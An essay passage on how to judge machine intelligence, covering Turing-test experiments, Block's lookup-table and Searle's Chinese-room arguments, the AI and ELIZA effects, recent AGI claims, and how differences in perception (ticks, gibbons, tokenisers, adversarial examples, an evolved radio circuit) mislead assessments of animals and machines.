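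In 2025 the pair reported results from the three-party version, which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* the following year. Dolan (2026) describes the set-up in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*. The participants were 126 students and 158 people from an online survey platform, and each played either a judge or a human chat partner. The judge used a split screen to talk to a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the human. A judge guessing at random would choose the program half the time.

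The researchers gave some programs a "persona prompt" telling them to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. They later repeated the experiment with 205 new people and fifteen-minute conversations.

| System | Length of chat | How often judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
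| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% |

GPT-4.5 easily passed the Turing test, with judges picking it as the human far more often than they picked the real person. But the scores are a poor guide to ability. Prompting GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona doubled its score without making it more capable. GPT-4o, which can write working software, scored slightly lower than ELIZA, a program that can only rearrange what the user types.

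The judges' methods explain much of this. Most made small talk, and they tended to pick as the human whoever made typing errors, didn't know things and avoided sounding formal. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says he doesn't think these are the kinds of intelligence Turing had in mind, and that the Turing test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

The Turing test is a bad test for a superhuman system because the more a system can do, the more it has to hide to pass. If a judge asks for the cube root of 300,763, a program that immediately answers "67" reveals that it is a machine, while one that says it has no idea seems human. A judge who correctly identifies a machine this way learns nothing about whether it is intelligent.

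The persona prompt may also have been unfair. Turing hoped a machine would pick up human fallibility by learning, without special coaching, and the prompt looks a lot like coaching. But an actor given a description of a character still has to improvise the lines, and GPT-5 improvised for fifteen minutes on whatever the judge brought up. Gonçalves accepts that language models can now pass. Bergen thinks they can appear human but may be less able to work out for themselves how to do so.

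Passing the Turing test is reasonable evidence that something flexible is producing the replies, since ELIZA, which relied on fixed tricks, did worse when judges had more time. But it is almost no evidence of how capable the system is.

### A machine that only looks up its answers

Some people would deny that a machine was intelligent even if it passed every conversation test, because they care how it produces its replies. The philosopher Ned Block gave the best-known argument for this position in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason, rather than being more intelligent than someone else.

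Block begins by removing the judge, because judges may be too harsh on an intelligent machine with a "machinish" style or too easily fooled by a mindless one, and it would be silly for a machine's intelligence to depend on how gullible its judges are. He supposes instead that we have a good definition of a sensible reply, imagines a machine that can reply sensibly to anything anyone types, and asks whether that would be enough to make it intelligent.

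In a small version of his counterexample, the judge can type only three different remarks and the conversation has two turns. The programmers write one sensible reply to each of the three openings. Each opening has three possible follow-ups, so they write nine more replies. These twelve replies cover every possible conversation. When the judge types a remark, the machine looks up the conversation so far in a table and prints the reply listed there.

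Block's machine does this for every conversation that could fit into an hour. McDermott adds that the table has to store pauses as well as words, since a person asked to divide 40,803 by 203 would need a moment. He also says that the conversations need a time limit, or no table would be long enough, and that the judges must not discuss their conversations with each other, because they might notice that the same table was behind all of them.

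Such a machine would pass, but it only matches and prints text. Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that any intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. He concludes that intelligence depends partly on a system's internal processing, and that two systems could behave identically in every possible situation while only one was intelligent.

Block's argument counts against a machine's intelligence only if its machinery is of a kind that could not amount to thinking, so it doesn't support dismissing a chatbot just because it doesn't work like a brain. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy. If psychologists then discovered that Martian minds work very differently from ours, he argues, it would be "crude human chauvinism" to decide that the Martians had never been intelligent.

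### Could the table exist?

The table in Block's machine would be too big to build. If the judge could choose from only 1,000 remarks at each turn, far fewer than in a real conversation, and an hour had room for thirty turns, there would be 10^90 possible conversations, or about ten billion for every atom in the observable universe. McDermott cites Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who argue that Block's machine therefore matters only if Turing was trying to define thinking. If he was claiming only that any machine that does well in the actual world thinks, a machine that could never exist is not a counterexample.

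I think sensible conversation is evidence of intelligence, because a machine that fits inside a building cannot have stored sensible replies on every subject and must be working most of them out. David Dowe and Alan Hájek, whom McDermott also cites, turn this into a requirement that the program be of reasonable size, so that it has to compress what it contains about the world. Block's argument still works against anyone who says that intelligence simply is sensible behaviour, but it gives us very little reason to doubt that a real machine that talks sensibly is intelligent.

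McDermott responds instead by asking where the table came from. If people wrote every entry, the intelligence is theirs. But engineers could also generate the table automatically, by taking a program that models a human mind and computing in advance its reply to every possible input. Engineers at the port could likewise run the scheduling program on every combination of ships, tides and weather, save the schedules and switch the program off. A clerk who cannot schedule anything could then look up each day's plan, and ships would wait no longer than before.

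It would be a mistake to test the clerk and conclude that no intelligence was involved. McDermott thinks people make this mistake about Block's machine by looking at the simple lookup routine and ignoring the table. He thinks the table might be as intelligent as the program it came from, but only for an hour, after which it runs out. It seems more natural to me to call the table a recording of intelligence, which isn't itself intelligent, just as a recording of a pianist isn't a pianist. On his view, Block's and mine, a judge who infers from the conversation that intelligence was involved somewhere is correct, though the judge might be wrong about where and when.

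A small version of Block's problem does come up in practice. A chatbot whose training data included an exam's questions and answers can repeat the answers, and Dolan mentions this as a reason to prefer live conversation to fixed tests. Examiners can deal with it by writing new questions, which would defeat a small table of stored answers but not Block's full table.

### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argued more broadly against the idea that running the right program is all there is to having a mind. In a later version for *Scientific American* (1990), he describes this view as the claim that thinking is only manipulating formal symbols.

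Searle, who does not understand Chinese, imagines sitting in a room with Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. When people outside pass in questions in Chinese, he uses the rules to choose which symbols to pass back, going only by their shapes. The rules are so good that his answers look like those of a native speaker, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, so he concludes that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

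The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of the system. Nobody expects a single brain cell to understand Chinese, so perhaps Searle doesn't understand it but the whole system of Searle, the rules and the baskets does. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, and he would still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese, and that the first might have no access to what the second understands. Other critics suggest connecting the room to cameras and limbs, so that its symbols have some link to the world. Searle replies that the cameras would only give him more symbols.

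Searle's Chinese room thought experiment depends on an intuition about what the man in the room would notice, and that intuition is less reliable at a realistic scale. If a reply took a trillion steps and he did one per second, he would need more than 31,000 years to finish it. It isn't obvious what we could learn about the whole process from his impressions during one of those seconds. This doesn't show that the room understands Chinese, but it is a reason to be less confident than Searle that it doesn't.

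Even if Searle is right, his argument has no bearing on how good the answers are. A room that understood nothing could still be superhuman at diagnosing illnesses, and if it were, the people outside would be foolish to ignore it. Searle's and Block's objections also require different evidence to answer. Showing that a chatbot works out its replies would answer Block's worry about lookup tables but not Searle's objection, since the man in the room may be working out his replies too.

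### When a solved task stops counting

The auditor may have been showing the AI effect, which an old joke in the field sums up as "AI is whatever machines haven't done yet." Gonçalves traces the effect to the time when machines still fail at a task and people assume that the task requires intelligence.

After Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, critics said that it had won by brute force, checking enormous numbers of moves without understanding the game. Some of these critics were surely changing their standard because a machine had met it. But Jefferson and Polanyi had rejected chess as a test of intelligence almost half a century earlier, when no machine could play it well, so their standard, whatever its faults, was not a reaction to a machine's success.

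It can also be right to drop a test after a machine passes it. Suppose a shipping firm notices that nine out of ten strong chess players are good at planning routes, so it starts using chess to select its planners. It then tries five chess engines, which beat every human applicant but can't plan a route. The firm should stop using chess to assess machines, though it can keep using it to assess people, because it has discovered that the link between chess and planning holds among people but not among engines.

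The firm would be prejudiced if it dropped the test without checking whether the engines could plan, or if it decided that the engines don't really choose good moves. Although chess turned out to be a bad test of general ability, it is still a good test of skill at chess.

Learning how a machine works can rightly change people's opinion of its intelligence, or it can prejudice them against it. An inspector who discovers that a port runs on a timetable should think it less intelligent, because a timetable would not respond to a storm. If she discovers instead that a program runs the port by searching through schedules, she has no such reason, because the search is how the program responds to storms.

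People may also change their idea of what makes humans special when they hear that machines are improving. In *The AI Effect* (2023), the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin found that people who had read about advances in AI rated distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human. This differs slightly from the AI effect, since someone could decide that warmth matters more to being human and still think a machine intelligent.

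People are starting to discount language as a sign of intelligence, as they did with chess, now that machines have mastered it. Gonçalves asks who would have said, before then, that learning and using language takes no intelligence. Sceptics can reply that we have since learned that a system can become fluent by learning patterns in vast amounts of text, which is a fair reason to trust fluency less as a sign of other abilities. Their case would be more convincing if they also named a task that machines cannot yet do and that would change their minds.

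### Seeing more than is there

The ELIZA effect is the opposite error. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA played a psychotherapist, using tricks that Block says would fit into two hundred lines of BASIC code. It looked for key words, which Weizenbaum had ranked. "Father" ranked above "everybody", so if someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, ELIZA might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. It also swapped "you" and "me". If it found no key word, it could bring up an earlier remark that had contained the word "my", or use a stock line. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately.

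In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, judges who knew that one of their two partners was a machine still chose ELIZA over a real person 23% of the time. Some of them were probably guessing, so the figure doesn't mean that nearly a quarter of judges saw a mind in it. Judges in the 2024 experiment also made the reverse error, taking about a third of the real people for machines. Both figures measure whether something seemed human, which is only loosely connected with whether it seemed intelligent.

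In his talk *There's No I in AI*, Pemberton, a computer scientist who helped design the languages of the web, argues that people see intelligence in today's chatbots that isn't there. He compares this to pareidolia, the tendency to see faces and other familiar things where there are none. One of his examples is a picture in which swans seem to be feeding fish. The swans are only wetting their food, and the fish eat what they drop.

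Pemberton is right that our impressions are unreliable, but that doesn't make them wrong in every case. People see faces in clouds and also on other people, so we have to look more closely to tell whether a particular face is real. Someone who watched the swans for long enough would see what they were doing, and Block notes that ELIZA rarely fools people for long if they set out to explore what it can do. Today's chatbots have held up under far more exploration than that, though they have sometimes failed in strange ways.

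The two effects also help explain why experts and the public can disagree about the same system. Casual users can easily credit it with more intelligence than it has, while the people who built it can explain what it does and so, by Turing's reasoning, are less tempted to call it intelligent.

### Has human-level AI already arrived?

In February 2026, *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). The linguist, Leon Bergen, is not the Bergen of the Turing tests. The comment concludes that "by reasonable standards" we already have artificial systems that are generally intelligent (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

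The comment does not rely on any single test. In the University of California's account of it, Johnson describes a series of increasingly difficult levels. The first is roughly that of the Turing test and requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next is expert level, which involves gold medals at olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The top level is superhuman and requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. The comment places the best language models at the expert level, and adds that general intelligence does not require the superhuman level, which very few people reach.

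Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, which reproduces part of the comment, lists evidence including GPT-4.5's 73% in the Turing test, a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, theorems that models helped leading mathematicians to prove, and scientific hypotheses that experiments later confirmed. The Turing test result is the weakest of these, since the people who ran the experiment say it measures humanlikeness. The mathematics is much stronger evidence, because imitating human habits such as typing errors doesn't help a model solve new olympiad problems.

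Chen and colleagues argue that we judge other people this way, inferring general ability from a range of successes. That is fair up to a point, but the shipping firm's inference from chess to planning worked only because people who are good at one tend to be good at the other. A critic can say that a language model might win olympiad medals without being competent at everyday tasks. The best answer is that the comment draws on many different tasks, which are much less likely to all be misleading in the same way.

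*Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), a set of notes on the comment, quotes a passage from it that accuses sceptics of "always predicting failure just beyond current achievements", and calls this dogma. The accusation is fair against sceptics who change the test every time, but not against those who published a test in advance and still use it.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and a large group of colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It draws on a theory of human mental abilities to divide these abilities into ten areas, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. The scores cover only models from 2025 and earlier, so they don't measure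 how close the systems of late 2026 are to meeting this definition.

Hendrycks and Chen may agree about how capable the models are but disagree about what general intelligence means. GPT-5 scored 29 of the 30 points for general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, which are the areas that exams and olympiads mostly test. It scored 28 of the other 70. People who think general intelligence means being able to do expert work in many subjects will focus on the first score, while those who think it requires everything a well-educated adult can do will focus on the second.

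### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

A zero for long-term memory is a factual claim that researchers can test. They can tell a model something on Monday, see whether it can use it on Friday, and raise the score if it can. METR and Naam disagree about whether a model's test results carry over to ordinary work, which researchers can also test. More data should gradually reduce disagreement on these questions.

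The argument about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was partly about facts. OpenAI claimed that the model had saturated ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% with two different harnesses (the software around the model) in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). People can argue about which harness is fairer, and further experiments would help.

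But ARC Prize also said that it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. A perfect score shows that a system can do the puzzles, but whether that makes it generally intelligent depends on the definition, so rerunning the test could not settle the question. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry's claims, disputed that Astra was AGI, as Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (2026).

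Disputes about mechanism are harder to sort out because only some are about facts. As a demonstration, Pemberton generates text from the first chapter of James Joyce's *Ulysses* by choosing each word according to which words follow which in the chapter. When he matches pairs of words, the result is nonsense with an Irish flavour. When he matches groups of four, the result is Joyce's own text, because the chapter has only about 7,000 words and most groups of four occur in it once. He says language models are the same thing on a much larger scale, with added statistics about meaning.

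If he means that they mostly copy, his claim is factual and probably false. His generator reads well only when it has something to copy, but the Mathematical Olympiad sets new problems every year, so good results there are hard to explain by copying. He might instead mean that nothing made of statistics could be intelligent, however well it performed. That view is closer to Searle's, and olympiad results are irrelevant to it. People often defend the second claim with evidence for the first, such as a silly mistake by an AI system, so it helps to ask which one a sceptic means.

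Aliman's standard for superintelligence is stricter still. A program would have to outdo human civilisation as a whole by repeatedly producing new theories that transform our understanding of the universe, and someone would first have to explain how it was built and why it could do this. Aliman thinks no algorithm can do this, but says what would count against that view. Yet a program could beat every living scientist at every problem they are working on now and still fall short of the standard, so anyone who adopted it would still call that program a tool.

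## How does what a system can perceive change the meaning of what it does?

In most disputes about chatbots, both sides can see the behaviour and would describe it in much the same way. A system is harder to judge when it responds to something that the people judging it cannot sense, because a sensible response may look to them like a blunder.

Suppose the port's engineers connect the program to a set of underwater microphones. One night it takes a tug off a job for no visible reason. The crew find nothing wrong and log a malfunction, but a week later the tug's gearbox fails. The program had responded to a slight change in the gearbox's hum, because such a change had come before most of the breakdowns in its records. The lorry driver who misread the empty berth only needed someone to tell him about the tanker, whereas the tug's crew could not have heard the change themselves.

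### The tick's world

Discussions of this problem usually use a term from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll. He used the German word *Umwelt*, or "perceptual world", for the part of the environment that an animal can sense and respond to. His best-known example, in *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men* (1934), is a tick waiting on a bush.

The female tick needs a meal of blood before she lays her eggs. She has no eyes, and Uexküll believed that she could not hear. When a mammal passes below, she smells the butyric acid from its skin and lets go. If she lands on hair, the touch makes her crawl until she finds a bare patch, and the warmth of the skin makes her bore into it. The mammal's colour, size and noise are not part of the world she perceives.

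Uexküll reports that ticks will suck any liquid through a membrane if it is at the right temperature. A tick has no sense of taste, but outside a laboratory the warm liquid under a skin is always blood. Someone who didn't know this might think a tick very stupid for filling itself with warm water. Uexküll also mentions ticks that had survived for eighteen years without feeding. Someone who observed them on a single day would have had no reason to think they were waiting for anything.

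Biologists have since found that ticks also detect carbon dioxide, and that some species sense a host's body heat from a distance. So Uexküll's account of the tick's world was an incomplete hypothesis. Any account of what a machine responds to is also a hypothesis that may be incomplete.

Hart's *How AIs See Our World* uses the tick as a model for thinking about AI. Hart suggests that people can work out how the world appears from a machine's position without supposing that the machine has feelings. Someone judging the machine can start by asking what it can sense and what it can do in response.

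### Gibbons, elephants and badly built tests

Psychologists have often tested animals by tying food to a string. *Patterned-String Tasks* describes a version in which the animal has to choose between two or more strings, only one of which leads to the food. Gibbons did badly in early string tests, which gave them a reputation for being less clever than other apes.

The strings had been lying on a flat surface. A gibbon's long fingers are good for swinging from branches, but its thumb is in the wrong place for picking a string off a table. In 1967 Benjamin Beck raised the strings to about shoulder height, where the gibbons could grasp them, and they solved the problems, as the primatologist Frans de Waal recounts in *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart Animals Are?* (2016). *Patterned-String Tasks* cites several other researchers who think that fine motor skill affects how well a species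 does in string tests generally.

An early test of self-recognition in elephants used an unsuitable mirror. In the standard test, an experimenter marks an animal where it can see the mark only in a mirror, then watches whether the animal touches it. Two Asian elephants failed in the 1980s, but their mirror was much smaller than they were and stood outside the enclosure, so it would have shown them mostly legs and bars. In 2006 Joshua Plotnik, de Waal and Diana Reiss gave three elephants at the Bronx Zoo a mirror about two and a half metres square, which they could touch and look behind. One elephant, Happy, repeatedly touched a white cross on her head. The other two did not touch their marks.

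Only one of the three elephants passed, so the result does not support the claim, sometimes made, that "elephants pass the mirror test". But one clear success is enough to show that the earlier failures were not evidence about the whole species. Plotnik later helped design a test that relied less on eyesight. In 2017 he and Rachel Dale asked elephants to hand over a stick that was sometimes tied to the mat they were standing on. The elephants stepped off the mat much more often when the stick was tied to it, which suggests they understood that their bodies were in the way.

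Elephants have also seemed poor at using sticks to reach food. An elephant holds a stick with its trunk, which is also its nose, so picking up the tool may interfere with smelling the food. In 2011 Preston Foerder and colleagues reported that a young elephant named Kandula never used sticks to reach fruit hanging overhead. Instead, Kandula rolled a large plastic cube under the fruit and stood on it.

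Beck's explanation deserved belief because it could have been proved wrong. Once the gibbons could pick up the strings, they still had to solve the problem, and if they had kept failing, blaming their hands would have been much less plausible. Without a test like this, these stories can tempt people to blame the apparatus for every failure. A tester who wants to excuse a machine's failure should likewise change only the supposed obstacle, leave the rest of the problem as hard as it was, and see whether the machine succeeds.

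### Why did chatbots miscount letters?

In 2024, many people asked chatbots how many times the letter "r" occurs in "strawberry", and the chatbots often answered "two". It was easy to conclude from this mistake that the chatbots understood nothing and that their fluent essays must be some kind of trick.

A language model receives text as numbers, not letters. A separate program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into pieces, or tokens, and replaces each with a number from a fixed list that may have 100,000 entries or more. "Strawberry" might arrive as a single number, or as three numbers standing for "str", "aw" and "berry". The numbers don't show how many times "r" occurs. A person who had only ever heard the word spoken would have a similar problem if asked to spell it.

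Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024), in *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer*, call tokens the "eye" of today's language models. They point out that ChatGPT cannot perceive what the letter "c" looks like, although a user can tell it that "c" is like a circle with a piece missing on the right. They cite experiments by Lee and Lim, who found that making models larger and training them on more data did not fix their weakness at spelling, as one would expect if the input lacked information about spelling.

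Tokens are only part of the explanation. In 2022 Ayush Kaushal and Kyle Mahowald found that they could often identify the letters in a token from a model's internal representation of it, and that this generally worked better with larger models. Models must therefore learn some information about spelling indirectly. Late in 2024 Tairan Fu and colleagues reported in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* that models could recognise the letters in a word but not count them, especially when a letter occurred more than twice. So these models had trouble with counting as well as perception.

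Newer models can write out their working before they answer, so they can spell the word with a separate token for each letter and then count the tokens. This makes the letters available to them, much as Beck made the strings available to the gibbons. The improvement also shows why the older models' miscount was poor evidence about their essays, even though it was good evidence that they were unreliable with letters.

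### Patterns that people cannot see

Observers reached a similar conclusion about image classifiers, the programs that label pictures. In 2013 researchers discovered that changing a photograph too slightly for anyone to notice could make a classifier give it an absurd label, such as "ostrich" for a school bus. Many people took these "adversarial examples" to be malfunctions. The programs seemed never to have learned what a bus looks like and to be reacting to noise.

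Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They started with ordinary photographs in ten categories. For each photograph, they picked a new category at random, altered the pixels very slightly until a classifier assigned it to that category, and relabelled it to match. A person looking at the collection would have seen dogs labelled as cats and ships labelled as frogs. The researchers then trained a new classifier on this collection alone and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

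The new classifier got 63% of the pictures right, compared with 95% for one trained on the original pictures. If the alterations had been noise, it should have got about 10%, the rate for guessing. In a harsher version of the experiment, every picture of a given kind received the same wrong label, so learning from the visible shapes would have produced wrong answers. The classifier still got 44%. The invisible alterations must therefore have carried information about which photographs show cats.

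In 2023, however, Ang Li and colleagues found that such patterns were largely useless to models trained in other ways, for example by filling in missing parts of pictures. This suggests that the patterns have as much to do with how people train classifiers as with cats. People can also detect the patterns slightly. In another experiment that year, researchers showed people pairs of slightly altered photographs and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. People chose the one altered towards "cat" a little more often than chance, even though both pictures plainly showed something else.

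Hart describes a practical use of the same difference between people and machines. Photographs taken in poor light are full of speckle, which image software normally removes to make them look better. In 2025 researchers kept the speckle because it held information that a machine could recover. Their processed pictures had ugly purple blotches, but a program could work out people's poses far better from them than from pictures brightened for human viewers.

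### Race in X-rays

Doctors do not expect to tell a patient's race from an X-ray, so it was natural to assume that a program given only the X-ray could not treat patients differently by race.

In 2022 Judy Gichoya and colleagues showed that this assumption was unsafe. They trained standard image models to predict patients' self-reported race from medical scans. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random patient from a racial group as more likely to belong to that group than a random patient from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays, between 0.87 and 0.96 on chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms.

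The researchers looked for an obvious clue that would explain this but found none. Predictions from body-mass index scored only 0.55, and predictions from the patients' diseases scored 0.61. The models still did well after the researchers filtered the images so heavily that human experts could barely recognise them as X-rays.

The models may be partly detecting differences in how hospitals X-ray their patients, so their predictions don't show that they found race in the bones. Race is a social category, and a hospital's images also reflect the equipment and the people who made them. In 2024 William Lotter reported that the way technicians take and process chest X-rays influences these predictions, and that allowing for this reduced one kind of diagnostic bias. Whatever the models are detecting, a radiologist who checks such a program's diagnosis against the image cannot see whether race affected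 it.

A system can also sense something and have no useful way of responding to it. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Hart recounts the accident investigators' finding that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, though a witness who saw that the car did not brake might have supposed that they had missed her. The investigators also found that the software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a cyclist. It had no specific provision for people crossing away from a marked crossing, a fault that better sensors would not have corrected.

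### The oscillator that turned out to be a radio

In the early 2000s, an experiment at the University of Sussex produced a machine that surprised its builders by what it could perceive. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes how they tried to "evolve" an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. They wanted it to run at 25,000 cycles per second without capacitors, the parts that normally set the timing.

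They gave a computer ten transistors and a board of switches that could connect them in a huge number of ways. The computer tried random arrangements, scored each one, and bred new arrangements from the best. A good score required a strong output signal with a steady frequency close to the target. The computer based each score on 20 readings taken over two thousandths of a second.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators. Some other circuits also scored well, and Bird and Layzell would have counted them as successes too if they had relied on the score alone. But an oscilloscope, which draws a signal on a screen, showed that these circuits produced only weak signals with unstable frequencies. At that point it would have been reasonable to dismiss them as noisy failures with misleadingly high scores.

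The circuits had passed the test without doing what it was meant to reward. They seem to have been picking up radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory and amplifying them, and the test was so short that the waves were steady enough to pass. Nobody had supplied an aerial, but the copper tracks on the circuit board acted as one, connected to an open switch with an extremely high electrical resistance. Bird and Layzell confirmed the high resistance by noticing that the output voltage of many of these circuits rose when someone brought a hand close to the board.

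Popular accounts describe a cleaner result than the oscilloscope showed. How We Get To Next's *Superintelligence Now!*, for example, claims that the circuit settled on a reliable wave almost indistinguishable from that of an oscillator designed by engineers.

Other circuits in the same line of work depended on the equipment around them. Some worked only while the oscilloscope used to measure them was plugged in, because electricity was leaking away through it. Some genuine oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. An engineer who tested one of those in another room would have found that it didn't work.

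The circuits did not understand radio, and it would be silly to call them cunning. Blind trial and selection found the trick in a part of the environment that the experimenters had not thought to include in their description. Bird and Layzell argue that this could hardly have happened in a computer simulation, which contains only the influences its programmer included. Someone judging an unfamiliar machine is limited in a similar way, because they can consider only the influences they have thought of.

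### Does a language model perceive anything?

Some people object that it makes no sense to attribute an Umwelt to a language model. A tick detects butyric acid, and the Sussex circuits picked up radio waves, but a chatbot receives only what people have written about such things. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that a language model receives descriptions of objects and states as tokens, rather than sensing them, and responds with more tokens. Some information may be lost in the process.

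Others go further and deny that any machine could have an Umwelt. Murdeshwar, in an essay written for a lecture course at the University of Tartu, discusses the biologist Claus Emmeche, who asked in 2001 whether a robot could have one. Emmeche thought of an Umwelt as something felt, and doubted that it could exist without the flexible self-organisation of living things. Murdeshwar is more persuaded by Tessa Leach, who takes nearly the opposite view that an object's Umwelt is whatever impression the environment makes on it, including the impression the floor makes on a robot's wheels.

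Neither definition of Umwelt helps much in judging behaviour. Emmeche's turns a question about what a machine responds to into one about consciousness, and Leach's is so broad that even a brick would have an Umwelt. Defining the term as what a system can sense and respond to excludes bricks without bringing in feeling.

This definition also helps people avoid seeing too much in a machine. Around 1950 the neurologist Grey Walter built small wheeled robots, which he called tortoises, that steered towards light. According to an account that Murdeshwar quotes, they seemed to have an "unseemly fascination" for women's legs, because the women's nylon stockings reflected the light.

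By this definition, a language model has a perceptual world made up of tokens. The objection is right that nearly everything in that world has passed through a human being first, but it is possible to learn a lot from second-hand information. A person blind from birth can know that ripe tomatoes are red, that orange is closer to red than to blue, and that a red light means "stop". Zimmerman and colleagues see no obvious reason why a description could not be as close to the real thing as one likes, although they insist that it is never the thing itself.

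The objection is also becoming less true. Many current models take in pictures and sound as well as text. Hart mentions OpenAI's Operator, an agent that could look at a web page and click on it. Operator is now part of ChatGPT. When a model runs an experiment on a computer, it can read the result without a person describing it first.

A system that learned from human descriptions will mostly divide the world into the same categories as people do, so people can follow much of what it does and recognise its intelligence more easily. People disagree about whether this would still be true of a system far more capable than those it learned from.

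### Will capable systems come to represent the world alike?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and three colleagues at MIT proposed the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", which holds that as AI models become more capable, they converge on the same internal picture of the world. They named it after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know real objects only by their shadows. A photograph of a dog and the sentence "a dog is running" are both shadows of one reality, so a model that learned enough from images should end up with much the same picture of the world as one that learned enough from text.

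The evidence comes from comparing what different models treat as similar. For each of a thousand captioned photographs, Huh and colleagues found the ten other photographs that an image model placed closest to it and the ten captions that a language model placed closest to its caption, then counted how many matched. The match tended to improve as the language models got better. The best score was about 0.16, or between one and two matches in ten, far above the one in a hundred or so expected by chance. Most of the neighbours still differed, and the researchers said it was unclear whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

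*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation, that systems come to represent the world alike when they develop under similar constraints, such as similar senses, goals, data and resources. On this view, today's models resemble one another and the human brain because their training data comes from what is basically a human perceptual world. People took the photographs, chose what to photograph and named the categories. By the same reasoning, a bee with a bigger brain and more experience would not arrive at human representations, because it would still have a bee's senses and goals.

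Bosch and colleagues argue that many of the differences between how image models and people see are adaptations. They point out that the differences look systematic, whereas mistakes on the way to one correct picture ought to look scattered. Most conventionally trained image models recognise objects largely by texture, while people rely more on overall shape, and models that perform better do not necessarily match brain activity better. A network trained to tell dog breeds apart picks up on different features from one trained to find tumours, and neither has the wrong picture of the world.

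The disagreement is narrower than the names suggest. Huh and colleagues accept that convergence can cover only information that both systems receive, and that a system built for one special purpose may not converge at all. Bosch and colleagues accept that some representations may be universal. For instance, echolocation, sight, touch and whiskers can all reveal a solid obstacle. They also predict that even a model large enough to contain every Umwelt would need a way to select the information that matters for its task, so only part of it would resemble any one creature.

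The two hypotheses lead to different expectations about how readable a superhuman system would be. If Huh and colleagues are right, greater ability should make systems more alike inside, so learning to read one should help people read the next. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues found some early support for this when they built a program that translates between the internal codes of different text models without learning from matched examples. But those models had all learned from human writing, so Bosch and colleagues could have predicted the result too.

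Even if superhuman systems all converged on the truth, people might not be able to follow them. The systems would resemble one another but might differ from us wherever our picture of the world is crude, much as astronomers with good telescopes agree that a star is double while people without them see a single point of light. The hypothesis does at least imply that the difference would be our mistake, and that we could in principle correct it.

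If Bosch and colleagues are right, a system's readability depends less on its ability than on how much its situation has in common with ours. A chatbot could become superhuman at law and remain fairly easy to follow, because it learned from human texts to do a human job. The port program with its microphones might be hard to follow even if it were a mediocre scheduler. Systems could also become less readable as developers train them less on human examples and more by trial and error, because they would then have less in common with us.

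The second view seems the safer basis for planning. Nearly all the evidence for convergence comes from models trained on human material, so it cannot show what would happen without that material. Bosch and colleagues propose training models on data that is much less human, such as smells or echoes, to see whether they still converge. Until somebody does this on a large scale, their own explanation is also mostly a prediction.

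### Could people recognise a concept that they lack?

A system that perceives the world differently from people might sort things into categories that people have no word for. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) imagine a community where people have started dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers feed medical records, weather data, crime reports and traffic records into an AI system. It reports that it has found the crucial factor, and gives as examples some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure.

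This could be a great discovery or complete nonsense. We usually find out what a stranger means by translating, but translation works only if both languages can express the idea. Cappelen and Dever suggest two alternatives. One is to build a bridge by finding an idea of our own that has a similar function but not exactly the same meaning. For example, "Ouch" does not describe anything, but a listener who takes it as "I am in pain" will understand the speaker well enough.

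The other option is to adopt the system's concept. People could call the factor "gloobish" and use the word as the system does. Cappelen and Dever warn that this is not enough if "gloobish" just means "whatever the machine is detecting", because people would then have a label without understanding what it refers to. To have the concept, they would need to stand in the right relation to what the system is tracking, and philosophers disagree about what that relation is, even for human words.

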